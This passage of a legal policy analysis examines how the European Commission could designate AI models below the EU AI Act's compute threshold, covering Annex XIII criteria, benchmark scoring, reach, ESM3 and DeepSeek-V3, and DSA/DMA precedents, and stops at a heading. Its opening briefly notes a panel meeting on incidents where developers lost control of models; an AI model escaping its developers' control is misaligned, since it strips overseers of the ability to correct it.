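The panel could not issue alerts until Article 90 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The late start made little difference, since the panel had no members until June. From June, its members could already advise the AI Office on classification, because the chapter that establishes the panel has applied since August 2025 (Article 113, ai-act-law.eu).

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. Its known work has been assisting the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and later contributed questions to the office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

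The members first met in person at that second meeting, on 23 November. They discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In its account, the Commission doesn't mention classifying particular models, but it says members could propose their own topics.

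## The criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold

When the European Commission designates a model whose training took less than 10^25 FLOP, it normally has to judge the model by the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. The annex, reproduced in Springflod's *Annex XIII*, lists seven, and the Commission must take all of them into account:

| Point | What the Commission considers | Who has the data |
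|---|---|---|
| (a) | The number of parameters | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes the model's files |
| (b) | The quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | The developer |
| (c) | Training compute, or a combination of estimates such as the cost, time and energy of training | The developer. Outsiders can make rough estimates |
| (d) | The kinds of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Anyone who can use the model, as far as inputs and outputs go |
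| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its tools | The developer, outside testers, and the AI Office if it runs its own tests |
| (f) | Whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The law presumes this once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model | The developer and other companies that host the model |
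| (g) | The number of registered end-users | The developer and every company that offers the model to the public |

The Commission doesn't appear to have settled how to measure any of these criteria except training compute. The most detailed proposals come from a pool of 15 outside experts that the Joint Research Centre ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The centre published six of their reports in October 2025, with a note that they don't represent the Commission's position.

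### Size, data and compute

Points (a), (b) and (c), which cover model size, data and compute, largely measure the same thing. For a standard language model, any two of the figures determine the third. In the Guidelines, the European Commission counts this as an advantage of compute, because one number reflects both size and data. But it would be counting the same fact three times if it treated a small model, a small data set and low compute as separate reasons against designation.

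**Parameters.** A large number of parameters doesn't guarantee a capable model. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) scored 15 language models by the task difficulty at which they succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.73, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 3.68. The number of parameters can also be ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and the annex doesn't specify which figure to use.

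**Data.** Token counts are comparable only between models trained on similar material. In a protein model, for example, a token may stand for a single amino acid. Data quality is even harder to compare because it has no agreed unit, but it may matter more than quantity. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, point out that a model's abilities can depend greatly on the quality of its data, which training compute doesn't capture.

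**Compute and its substitutes.** A model below the threshold will usually score low on compute, so this criterion will tend to count against designation. If the developer won't provide a compute figure, training time, energy use and cost are useful substitutes, but each has a weakness. Training time depends on how many chips the developer used, energy use for the same compute falls as chips improve, and cost depends on what the developer includes. DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3, for example, covered the final training run but not the earlier research and experiments.

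### Inputs and outputs

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images or sound. Modalities are the easiest criterion to check, because customers can see what a model accepts and returns. But on their own they are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. A model that handles biological sequences, for example, might help a chemist make a more stable enzyme, or help someone change a virus so that vaccines no longer work against it.

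Point (d) also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities "for each modality". The Commission hasn't adopted any such thresholds yet, but the wording suggests that it should compare a model with the best models of the same modality. Under that reading, poor coding ability wouldn't exempt an image model that matched the best image models. The wording also gives some support to the view that a model can have high-impact capabilities in one field without matching the frontier overall.

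### Benchmarks, autonomy and tools

Point (e) is the most informative criterion because it concerns what a model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues designed a method for condition (a) of Article 51 (high-impact capabilities), but the evidence it produces would also be relevant here.

They ran four public benchmarks on 33 models: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. That one combination explained 69% of the variation, and it gives each model a single score:

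Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark result is a number between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. For illustration, the researchers used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Removing any one benchmark changed the ranking of the models only slightly.

To save developers work, they suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and neither would one that then scores below 40% on GPQA Diamond or below 45% on MATH. These percentages are also only illustrations. Models that passed would take the remaining tests, which in a real version would include two sets of longer tasks in software and machine-learning engineering.

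A badly run test can make a strong model look weak. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 in the trial, below the much older Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The researchers describe this as a known fault in a proof of concept. It would be a serious mistake in a real designation, and a developer that wants to avoid the heavier duties has a reason to get a low score on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's result prevail if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the method the developer claimed to use. They also expect market pressure to provide some protection, since a low published score makes a model harder to sell.

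Benchmarks also become outdated. The researchers thought HumanEval might already be too easy by May 2025, and recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. At that rate, a set chosen in mid-2025 would have changed twice by now. A delegated act would be a slow way to make such changes, unless it set only the method and left the details to the AI Office.

Autonomy and tool access are harder to assess because they depend partly on the product around the model. Burden and colleagues note that web search or a calculator can let a model do tasks that it couldn't do alone, so they would fix the permitted tools before testing and give every model the same ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a command line, the ability to run Python, and a tool for editing code. Using the same tools makes the comparison fair, but it may miss what happens after release, because anyone can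 connect an open model to tools that the testers never tried.

### Reach and registered users

The only numerical threshold in Annex XIII is 10,000 registered business users. A model with at least that many is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market through its reach. This presumption is much weaker than the compute presumption in Article 51, because it settles only one of the seven criteria and places no duties on the developer.

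The figure can overstate or understate how widely businesses use a model. The presumption applies to a model "made available" to business users, which, read literally, requires only that they have access. If a cloud company with 10,000 business customers in the EU added a model to its catalogue, the model might meet the presumption that day, before anyone had tried it. But thousands of companies could download an open model and run it on their own servers without registering anywhere, so they might not be counted. The annex also counts a bank and a one-person design studio as one business user each.

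Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, and it has no threshold. This number may differ from the number of people who use the model, because an account may be dormant and one person may have several. People also usually register with a chatbot rather than a model, and the chatbot's owner can quickly replace the model behind it.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose measuring active use instead. They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, which leaves out someone who merely reads an article that the model wrote. Companies that offer a model would report three monthly figures for each one:

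- the number of registered users who send more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- the number of internet addresses that do so on sites without registration
- the number of users who do so through an API, the connection that lets other software call the model.

The minimum number of requests for counting someone as a user would be above one, to exclude people who try a model only once. User counts from API data can be far too low, because a single API customer may run an app with a million users. Under the proposal, the app's owner would therefore report as well. This would count some people twice, but the expected effect on the totals is negligible.

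They expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. The number of users would become relevant to systemic risk only at a much higher level, perhaps millions. They don't give exact numbers because too little is known about how many people in the EU use each model, and they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting any thresholds.

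Röttger and colleagues reject the figures that outsiders can collect. Downloads, search traffic and press coverage measure popularity, but not how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. Surveys would also fail, because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model or version they are using.

The Commission would therefore need data from the companies that offer models. Article 91 lets it demand information from a model's developer, but gives it no obvious power over a cloud company that only hosts someone else's open model. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the compulsory reporting they propose.

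Their counts would also need some adjustment to fit the Guidelines. They would count users separately for each dated version of a model, but the Commission usually treats such versions as one model. It would have to add the counts together without double-counting people who used more than one version.

### No weights and no pass mark

The Commission decides how much each criterion in Annex XIII matters, since the annex doesn't rank them or set a total that a model must reach. The Commission could designate a model with extraordinary test scores and few users, or one with good scores and a great many users.

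This flexibility is useful because the list has to cover models nobody has built yet. But it also means that a developer below the compute threshold can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies. Although the developer can estimate its training compute to within 30%, it can't predict how officials will weigh a strong coding score against a modest number of customers. Two developers with similar models may also find it hard to tell whether the Commission has treated them alike.

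The Commission could make the annex more precise without a new law, because Article 52(4) lets it amend Annex XIII by delegated act, "specifying and updating" the criteria. It could, for example, define an active user, raise the figure of 10,000, or name particular benchmarks. Dropping reach as a criterion would be harder to describe as an update. There is no sign that such an act is close, and the Commission had set this work aside in its internal priorities for 2026.

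### Two models below the threshold

ESM3 and DeepSeek-V3 are useful test cases because both are unusual. ESM3 is very good in one specialised field, while DeepSeek-V3 is a broad language model that was cheap to train. The table uses DeepSeek's own figures for V3's size and data.

| Criterion | ESM3, largest version | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 98 billion | 671 billion, with 37 billion active for each token |
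| Data | 771 billion protein tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly text and code |
| Training compute | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, 11% of the threshold | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 33% of the threshold |
| Inputs and outputs | Protein sequence, structure and function | Text, including code |
| Capabilities | A leading model for protein design | Fifth of the 33 models that Hobbhahn and colleagues tested |
| Business users and end-users in the EU | No reliable public figure | No reliable public figure |

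Both models came out before August 2025, so even if the Commission designated them now, their developers would presumably have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### ESM3, a protein model

ESM3 works with a protein's chain of amino acids, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies some of this information, such as part of the chain and a description of the desired function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design proteins that don't exist in nature and to screen thousands of variants by computer before making any in a laboratory.

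*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* bases its call for designation on a seven-step risk chain, from the intention to carry out a biological attack to the release of the agent. The paper concludes that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. An attacker has to complete every step, so making several easier raises the chance that the attempt succeeds.

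The Commission can designate ESM3 only if it is a general-purpose AI model and meets the criteria in Annex XIII. For the first condition, the paper relies on recital 98, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. For the second condition, the paper cites ESM3's leading position in protein design and the annex's explicit mention of biological sequences.

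The evidence of danger is limited. The researchers rated the seven steps using their own judgement, based on ESM3's documentation and not on experiments. They acknowledge that obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection remain serious obstacles. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

The larger difficulty is that ESM3 would have to be a general-purpose model. The European Commission looks for 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text, but ESM3 generates proteins. In July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still described the test as compute plus language, images or audio, so the Commission doesn't seem to have extended it to other kinds of output.

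The paper treats this test as ruling out ESM3. Under paragraph 20 of the Guidelines, however, a model that fails the test is still general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find a sequence that folds into a given shape, and label a protein's function. The Act doesn't settle how broadly to define a task, so these could count as a wide range of tasks or as several versions of one.

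The Commission's examples suggest that ESM3 may be out of scope. The Commission considers a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to model "weather patterns or physical systems" to be out of scope if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. ESM3 used about the same amount of compute and also models a part of nature.

Supporters of designation can reply that Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences would be pointless if no biology model could ever be general-purpose. The argument is good but not decisive, because language models can also learn to read and write DNA or protein sequences, and the mention would still have a use if it applied only to those that do.

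The method that Burden and colleagues propose for identifying general-purpose models would probably exclude ESM3 as well. It first rules out models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. ESM3 might pass this step, since the instructions don't have to be text. The method then tests attention and search, comprehension and expression, abstraction, and logical and quantitative reasoning. ESM3 outputs amino acids, so it is hard to see how anyone could test its logical reasoning.

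Their method also has problems. They suggest that an average of 4.0 on their difficulty scale matches what people intuitively regard as general-purpose. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.73, would fall short, even though its training compute is more than three times the threshold for systemic risk. So would GPT-4o, at 3.90. A lower cut-off would include both models, but also many small ones.

The case for ESM3 also contains an error that affects which version the Commission could designate. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest version. For 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The higher figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version if its developer, EvolutionaryScale, went through the data a little more than twice.

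The smallest version worries the researchers most because anyone can download it, whereas the larger versions are available only through an online service with safety filters. By the corrected figure, the small version's training compute is about a fifteenth of the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's test, so it fails on compute as well as on language. The version most likely to qualify as general-purpose therefore already has some protection against misuse. Designating the small version would also not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

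*The Case for ESM3* accepts that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Designation is the quickest of the four remedies it proposes. The others are revising the Guidelines, amending the Act so that a model needn't be general-purpose to be designated, and using other EU laws such as export controls. The paper favours combining designation with revised Guidelines. The Commission would do better to revise the Guidelines first, which it can do alone, because otherwise EvolutionaryScale could defend itself by quoting the Commission's own example of a model of physical systems.

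### DeepSeek-V3, a cheaply trained language model

DeepSeek-V3 has no trouble qualifying as a general-purpose model. It writes text and code, and its training took about 33 times the compute in the Commission's test. In early 2025 it was also a good example of what Annex XIII is for. Its results in the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues were 76.3% on MMLU-Pro, 55.1% on GPQA Diamond, 66.2% on MATH and 88.4% on HumanEval:

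2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

The published score is 1.83, which the weights shown here don't reproduce exactly because they are rounded. GPT-4o scored 0.99 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, although Meta had used more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek. The law presumes high-impact capabilities for the Llama model but not for the stronger DeepSeek model.

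By August 2025, when the Commission could first have designated V3, the model had probably fallen too far behind the frontier to qualify on capabilities. It qualifies easily if GPT-4o is the reference model, but by July 2025 the researchers thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They hadn't tested o1 itself, but its preview version scored 2.79, well above V3.

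The Commission could have answered that V3 was only one version of the model. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base, and under the Guidelines the two count as a single model. The faulty trial is not a useful measure of R1's abilities, but indirect evidence suggests they were strong. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 4.40 in the tests by Burden and colleagues, close to the 4.44 scored by OpenAI's o1-mini.

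By December 2026 all of these models are far behind the best ones, so a designation of V3 would have to rest mainly on its reach. Suppose that 12,000 registered business users and four million other people in the EU use it (these numbers are invented). The model would meet the presumption in point (f) and have the millions of users that Röttger and colleagues have in mind. Would that be enough for designation?

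### Whether reach alone can justify designation

The best argument that a model can be designated for its impact alone is the wording of Article 51(1)(b). A model qualifies if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in condition (a), and the word "or" suggests that impact can be enough. Recital 111 is clearer, describing a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The European Commission also accepts, in its answers to common questions, that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks, for instance through their reach.

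Röttger and colleagues also argue that a model can harm society without being advanced. A chatbot that has a political slant, repeats stereotypes or gets climate science wrong may have little effect on any one person, but across millions of users the small effects could add up to a change in what a society believes. They consider these harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but almost certain to be happening already. They propose reach as one of several criteria.

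The definition of systemic risk, however, suggests that a large number of users can't substitute for high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and reach appears only as one way such a risk can affect the market.

Much depends on what "specific" means, and Hacker and colleagues consider three possibilities:

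- **A kind of risk that only the most advanced models create.** This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **A level of risk that is significantly higher in the most advanced models.** Help with biological weapons would count if frontier models gave attackers much more of it than older ones do.
- **Any risk from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them.** Producing text is such an ability, so biased text on a large scale would count.

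The scholars would like the law to be as broad as the last reading, but they conclude that the middle one fits it best. On that reading, V3's biases would count only if the most advanced models were significantly more biased than less advanced ones, and there is no obvious reason they would be.

DeepSeek could also cite the Guidelines, in which the European Commission accepts that a notified model without high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk. If that is true of a model above the compute threshold, it ought to be true of one below it. The Commission could reply that the passage is about condition (a), and that it has reserved the right to designate such a model later under Annex XIII. But the definition of systemic risk is the same for both conditions.

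Recital 111 doesn't resolve the conflict, because a recital can't override an article. The phrase "an impact equivalent" has no plain meaning, because condition (a) mentions only capabilities and gives no impact to compare against.

The most convincing reading gives effect to both provisions: reach can make up for a modest shortfall in capabilities, but it can't replace them. A free model that is slightly worse than the best ones at finding flaws in software, but has millions of users, could contribute to as many attacks as a better model with a few thousand paying customers. Its impact would be equivalent, and the risk would still come from an advanced ability. V3 might have fitted this description in 2025, but in late 2026 it no longer does. Designating it based on its users alone would probably be unlawful, though no court has ruled on the point.

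Another practical objection is that the heavier duties were designed mainly for frontier risks. According to Hacker and colleagues, the code of practice doesn't single out discrimination or false information as risks, though developers may still have to consider them. Röttger and colleagues, who studied the code's third draft, think most of its commitments could also cover bias, for example if developers added bias tests to their model reports. But protecting a model's files from theft wouldn't reduce bias, and V3's files are already public.

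If the rules covered widely used but unremarkable models, the AI Office would also need experts on bias and public debate as well as on weapons and hacking, and more companies would have the heavier duties. Hacker and colleagues think lawmakers should make this choice openly, by defining systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and then setting out separately which models have to meet the Article 55 duties.

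## How the EU designates large online platforms

The European Commission is not known to have designated any AI models, but since 2023 it has designated dozens of online services under two other laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal and harmful content online, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) with the market power of the biggest technology companies. Like the AI Act, both combine reporting by companies with decisions by the Commission. Some of the AI Act's wording seems to come from the DMA.

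### The Digital Services Act

The DSA places its strictest duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines. The Commission designates a service as very large if 10% of the EU's population, currently 45 million people, visit it each month (Peers, 2026). Companies publish their own counts of average monthly EU users and must update them every six months, according to *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* (Chandler, 2026). The stricter duties, such as assessing and reducing the service's "systemic risks", begin four months after designation.

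This leaves the Commission little room for judgement. A platform with 50 million users can't avoid designation by arguing that it is harmless, and the Commission can't designate one with 30 million users even if it seems harmful.

The European Commission designated the first 17 platforms and two search engines on 25 April 2023, based on the user numbers they had published (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2023). By 31 August 2026 the total was 28 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November 2026, gives each service's owner, designation date, user numbers and the main enforcement steps since designation.

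### Disputes over user counts

Companies supplied most of the user numbers on the DSA list, and the Commission withholds judgment on how they calculated them. In a few cases, it has done more than withhold judgment.

The European Commission designated the pornography sites Pornhub and Stripchat on 20 December 2023, and it lists its own findings on their user numbers instead of the companies' figures. It still puts Pornhub above 45 million users, but it found that Stripchat was below that threshold and ended its designation on 27 May 2025. For Booking.com, the Commission lists only "above 45" million users and reserves the right to take action under Article 24(2), which requires platforms to publish their user numbers.

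Zalando and the Commission disagree about which users count toward the designation threshold. The fashion retailer sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the DSA. The shop has 74.5 million monthly users, but Zalando counts only 26.8 million for third-party content, well below the threshold. The Commission designated it anyway, and Zalando challenged the decision in court.

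Another difficulty is that counts of users and visits can't be added together. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold, and 132.5 million visits by people who weren't logged in.

Even a familiar measure like monthly users therefore needs detailed rules on what to include, much as training compute needs rules on synthetic data and merged models. But for Pornhub and Stripchat, the Commission could still reach its own conclusion about the number of users.

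### The Digital Markets Act

Under the DMA, the Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for particular services, such as an app store or a browser. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- The company had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states.
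- The service had at least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year.
- The service reached both of those user numbers in each of the last three years.

The threshold of 10,000 registered business users in Annex XIII of the AI Act probably comes from the Digital Markets Act, although that law counts active users.

A company that meets the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. Once the Commission has complete information, it has 45 working days to decide whether to designate the company. A designated company has six months to comply.

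Seven companies notified the Commission in the first round: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung, according to Engineers Ireland's *Digital Markets Act European Commission designates six gatekeepers*. In September 2023 the Commission designated all but Samsung, covering 22 services. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* now lists 23. The Commission added Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, in April 2024 and Booking.com in May 2024, and removed Facebook Marketplace in April 2025.

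Meta got Marketplace removed from the DMA's list by changing the service. In March 2024, it asked the Commission to end the designation, arguing that it had removed business users and now allowed only sales between consumers. The Commission agreed 13 months later, after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Marketplace was the first service to leave the list.

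### Rebuttals that succeeded

A company that meets the thresholds can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its service is "exceptionally" not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. It must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments", the same words as in Article 52(2) of the AI Act. The Commission can reject arguments that don't "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If the arguments do, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months.

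Companies have kept at least twelve services out of the DMA in this way:

| Date of decision | Services | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | No market investigation |
| February 2024 | iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Investigation of about five months |
| May 2024 | X Ads, TikTok Ads | No market investigation |
| October 2024 | X | Investigation of about five months |
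| February 2026 | Apple Ads, Apple Maps | No market investigation |

The four investigations into Apple's and Microsoft's arguments began on the day of the first designations, according to SCL's *European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act* (2023). Opera, which makes a rival browser, has asked the EU's General Court to annul the resulting decision on Edge.

The most recent case took only ten weeks. Apple notified the Commission about Apple Ads and Apple Maps on 27 November 2025 and sent its rebuttal at the same time. On 5 February 2026, the Commission accepted that neither was an important gateway.

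Bing is the most useful precedent for AI developers. It has 119 million monthly users in the EU, enough to put it in the DSA's strictest class, but Google Search has 364 million. Microsoft could therefore concede that Bing was large and still argue that it wasn't an important gateway. A developer whose model is just above 10^25 FLOP would similarly argue that the model passes the numerical test but is far behind the leaders. The DMA record suggests the Commission takes such arguments seriously when the gap is wide.

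The Commission doesn't accept every rebuttal. ByteDance argued that it wasn't a gatekeeper for TikTok, but the Commission designated it anyway. The General Court upheld that decision, and ByteDance has appealed.

### iPadOS and the cloud services

The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the DMA's thresholds. The Commission has to show that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that the service is an important gateway, and that the company's position is entrenched or soon will be.

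The Commission has completed one such case so far. On 5 September 2023 it opened an investigation into iPadOS, which had too few end-users in the EU to meet the threshold. But iClarified's *EU Says Apple iPadOS Must Comply With Digital Markets Act* (2024) reported that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users. The Commission also found that the number of end-users was close to the threshold and likely to rise, and that both groups would find it hard to leave. It designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024, just under eight months after opening the investigation, compared with the 12-month target described by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

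Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud computing services in the EU, may be designated next. The European Commission opened investigations into both on 18 November 2025 and announced its preliminary view on 25 June 2026. In *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the Commission accepts that neither meets the thresholds. It relies instead on their turnover, investment and established customers, and on the difficulty of switching to a competitor. It also considers the two companies' AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud service.

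*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted the designations and planned to adopt them in November. As of early December, there is no public sign that it has done so, and the 12-month target has passed.

Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services when the Commission opened the cloud cases, and Apple became one for iOS, Safari and the App Store on the day the iPadOS case began. The Commission was therefore dealing with all three companies on other matters during these investigations. Applying Annex XIII of the AI Act may be harder, because a developer that has never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP may have had little contact with the AI Office before it becomes a candidate for designation.

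### ChatGPT and other chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, almost three times the threshold for designation. Nobody seems to have doubted the numbers, but the decision took ten months because it was unclear whether a service that writes answers, and doesn't just list links, is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the law should look at what the service does for its users. The Commission reached the same conclusion, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

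On 2 February 2026 Virkkunen wrote that the Commission aimed to reach a decision in the first quarter, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. In April Chandler relayed a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the decision was days away, but it came four months later.

The designation applies to a service and doesn't determine the AI Act status of the models behind it. If OpenAI replaces the model that powers ChatGPT, the designation continues. It also covers only part of the product. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the new duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, and notes that the 159.1 million search users OpenAI now reports are only some of its users. But the Commission gains the power to investigate the functions behind the service and "any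 related system", which could give it a second way to learn about OpenAI's models.

In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation that covers another chatbot, Grok, through X, the platform that hosts it. X has been on the DSA list since 2023. The Commission has not designated any chatbot under the DMA, and none of the 23 services on the Gatekeepers Portal is a chatbot.

### The three procedures side by side

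| | DSA | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Publish its user numbers every six months | Notify within two months of meeting the thresholds | Notify within two weeks |
| Deadline for the Commission's decision | None | 45 working days for a service that meets the thresholds; a target of 12 months for one that doesn't | None |
| Rebuttal by a company above the threshold | No, though it can dispute the count | Yes, with the notification | Yes, with the notification |
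| Designation below the threshold | No | Yes, after a market investigation | Yes, under Annex XIII |
| Start of the heavier duties | Four months after the Commission informs the company | Within six months of designation | When the model meets condition (a), or when the Commission informs the developer of an Annex XIII designation |
| Way out | The service stays below the threshold for a year | The facts change substantially | Reassessment after six months, for Annex XIII designations only |
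| Public list | Yes, with user numbers | Yes | Required, but apparently not published |

The AI Act's lack of a deadline for decisions does little harm when a developer notifies its model and doesn't object, because the model then enters the systemic-risk class without a decision. The platform laws depend more on prompt decisions. For example, OpenAI had none of the DSA's heavier duties during the ten months the Commission was considering whether to designate ChatGPT.

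A deadline for the Commission would help most with rebuttals. The hypothetical developer notifies the Commission of a 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP model on 18 January 2027 and argues that it poses no systemic risk. If the AI Act had the DMA's limit of 45 working days and the file was complete, the Commission would have to answer by 22 March, ten days before the 60-day training run ends. Under the current rules, the developer could release the model before the Commission answers.

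The AI Act also has no grace period like the four or six months in the platform laws. Its absence is easier to justify for a developer that planned a huge training run than for one whose model the Commission designates unexpectedly under Annex XIII.

The DSA's threshold is also easier to keep up to date. If the EU's population changes by at least 5%, the Commission must adjust the 45 million figure to keep it at 10% of the population. The AI Act has no such formula for its compute threshold.

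### What carries over to AI models

The Commission's record with platforms is good evidence that it can run a system based on self-reporting, accept some rebuttals and occasionally designate a service below the threshold. It is weaker evidence of how well such a system would work for AI models.

Outsiders can check user numbers more easily than training compute. People visit a platform under its own name, so research firms can survey them or measure traffic to the site. Training happens inside a data centre, and Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If an outsider's estimate of 45 million users had the same error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 million to 99 million. At least eight of the 28 services on the DSA list have reported between 45 and 99 million users, so estimates with that much error couldn't reliably confirm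 that they belonged there.

A platform can lose its designation by losing users. Stripchat left the DSA's strictest class when its user numbers were too low, and Meta reduced the number of businesses on Marketplace until the service no longer qualified. A model's training compute never falls, so the AI Act needs a clear way out for obsolete models more than the platform laws need one for shrinking services.

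Models also become outdated much faster than platforms. All 19 services the Commission designated in April 2023 were still on the DSA list in November 2026, so a few months' delay in designating them would have made little difference to how long the duties applied. The DMA can require three years of user numbers before it presumes that a company's position is entrenched, but few models stay near the frontier for even one year. DeepSeek-V3 had probably fallen too far behind to qualify on its capabilities within about eight months of its release, roughly as long as the Commission took to designate iPadOS.

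## The developer's rights before a decision is taken

Designation triggers the heavier duties immediately, so a developer's best chance to prevent a mistake is before the Commission decides. Article 52 of the AI Act has no rules for that stage. The main protection is Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission when it decides an individual case. It gives a company the right to be heard before the Commission takes a measure that would adversely affect the company. The company may also see its file, except for other people's confidential information, and the Commission must give reasons for its decision.

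### A gap in the Guidelines

Paragraph 36 of the European Commission's Guidelines applies these rights to developers who argue that their notified model poses no systemic risk. Before rejecting their arguments, the Commission will send them a draft decision and give them access to the file. It makes neither commitment in the paragraphs on designation (43 to 47).

General EU law requires the Commission to hear a developer before designating its model. The Commission cites the Charter as the basis for the draft letter, and the Charter's right to be heard isn't limited to cases where the Commission rejects a developer's arguments. The EU courts also treat it as a general principle that applies even where a law doesn't mention it. An Annex XIII designation affects a developer more than a rejection does, because it creates new duties rather than confirming existing ones.

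The Omnibus adds Article 75d, which gives rights of defence and access to the file to companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawmakers added nothing similar for the designation of models. The Commission could hardly rely on that omission, though, because an ordinary EU law can't remove a Charter right.

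General law leaves the form of the hearing open. The Commission could probably send a letter with its main facts, evidence and reasoning instead of a full draft decision, and the Charter doesn't set a minimum number of days for the developer's reply.

ByteDance has already tested these rights in a platform case, arguing that the Commission infringed its rights of defence when it designated the company under the Digital Markets Act. The General Court (2024) rejected the argument, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The issue came up again on appeal, and Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* describes the right to be heard as one of the two main issues at the hearing.

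### What Article 94 adds

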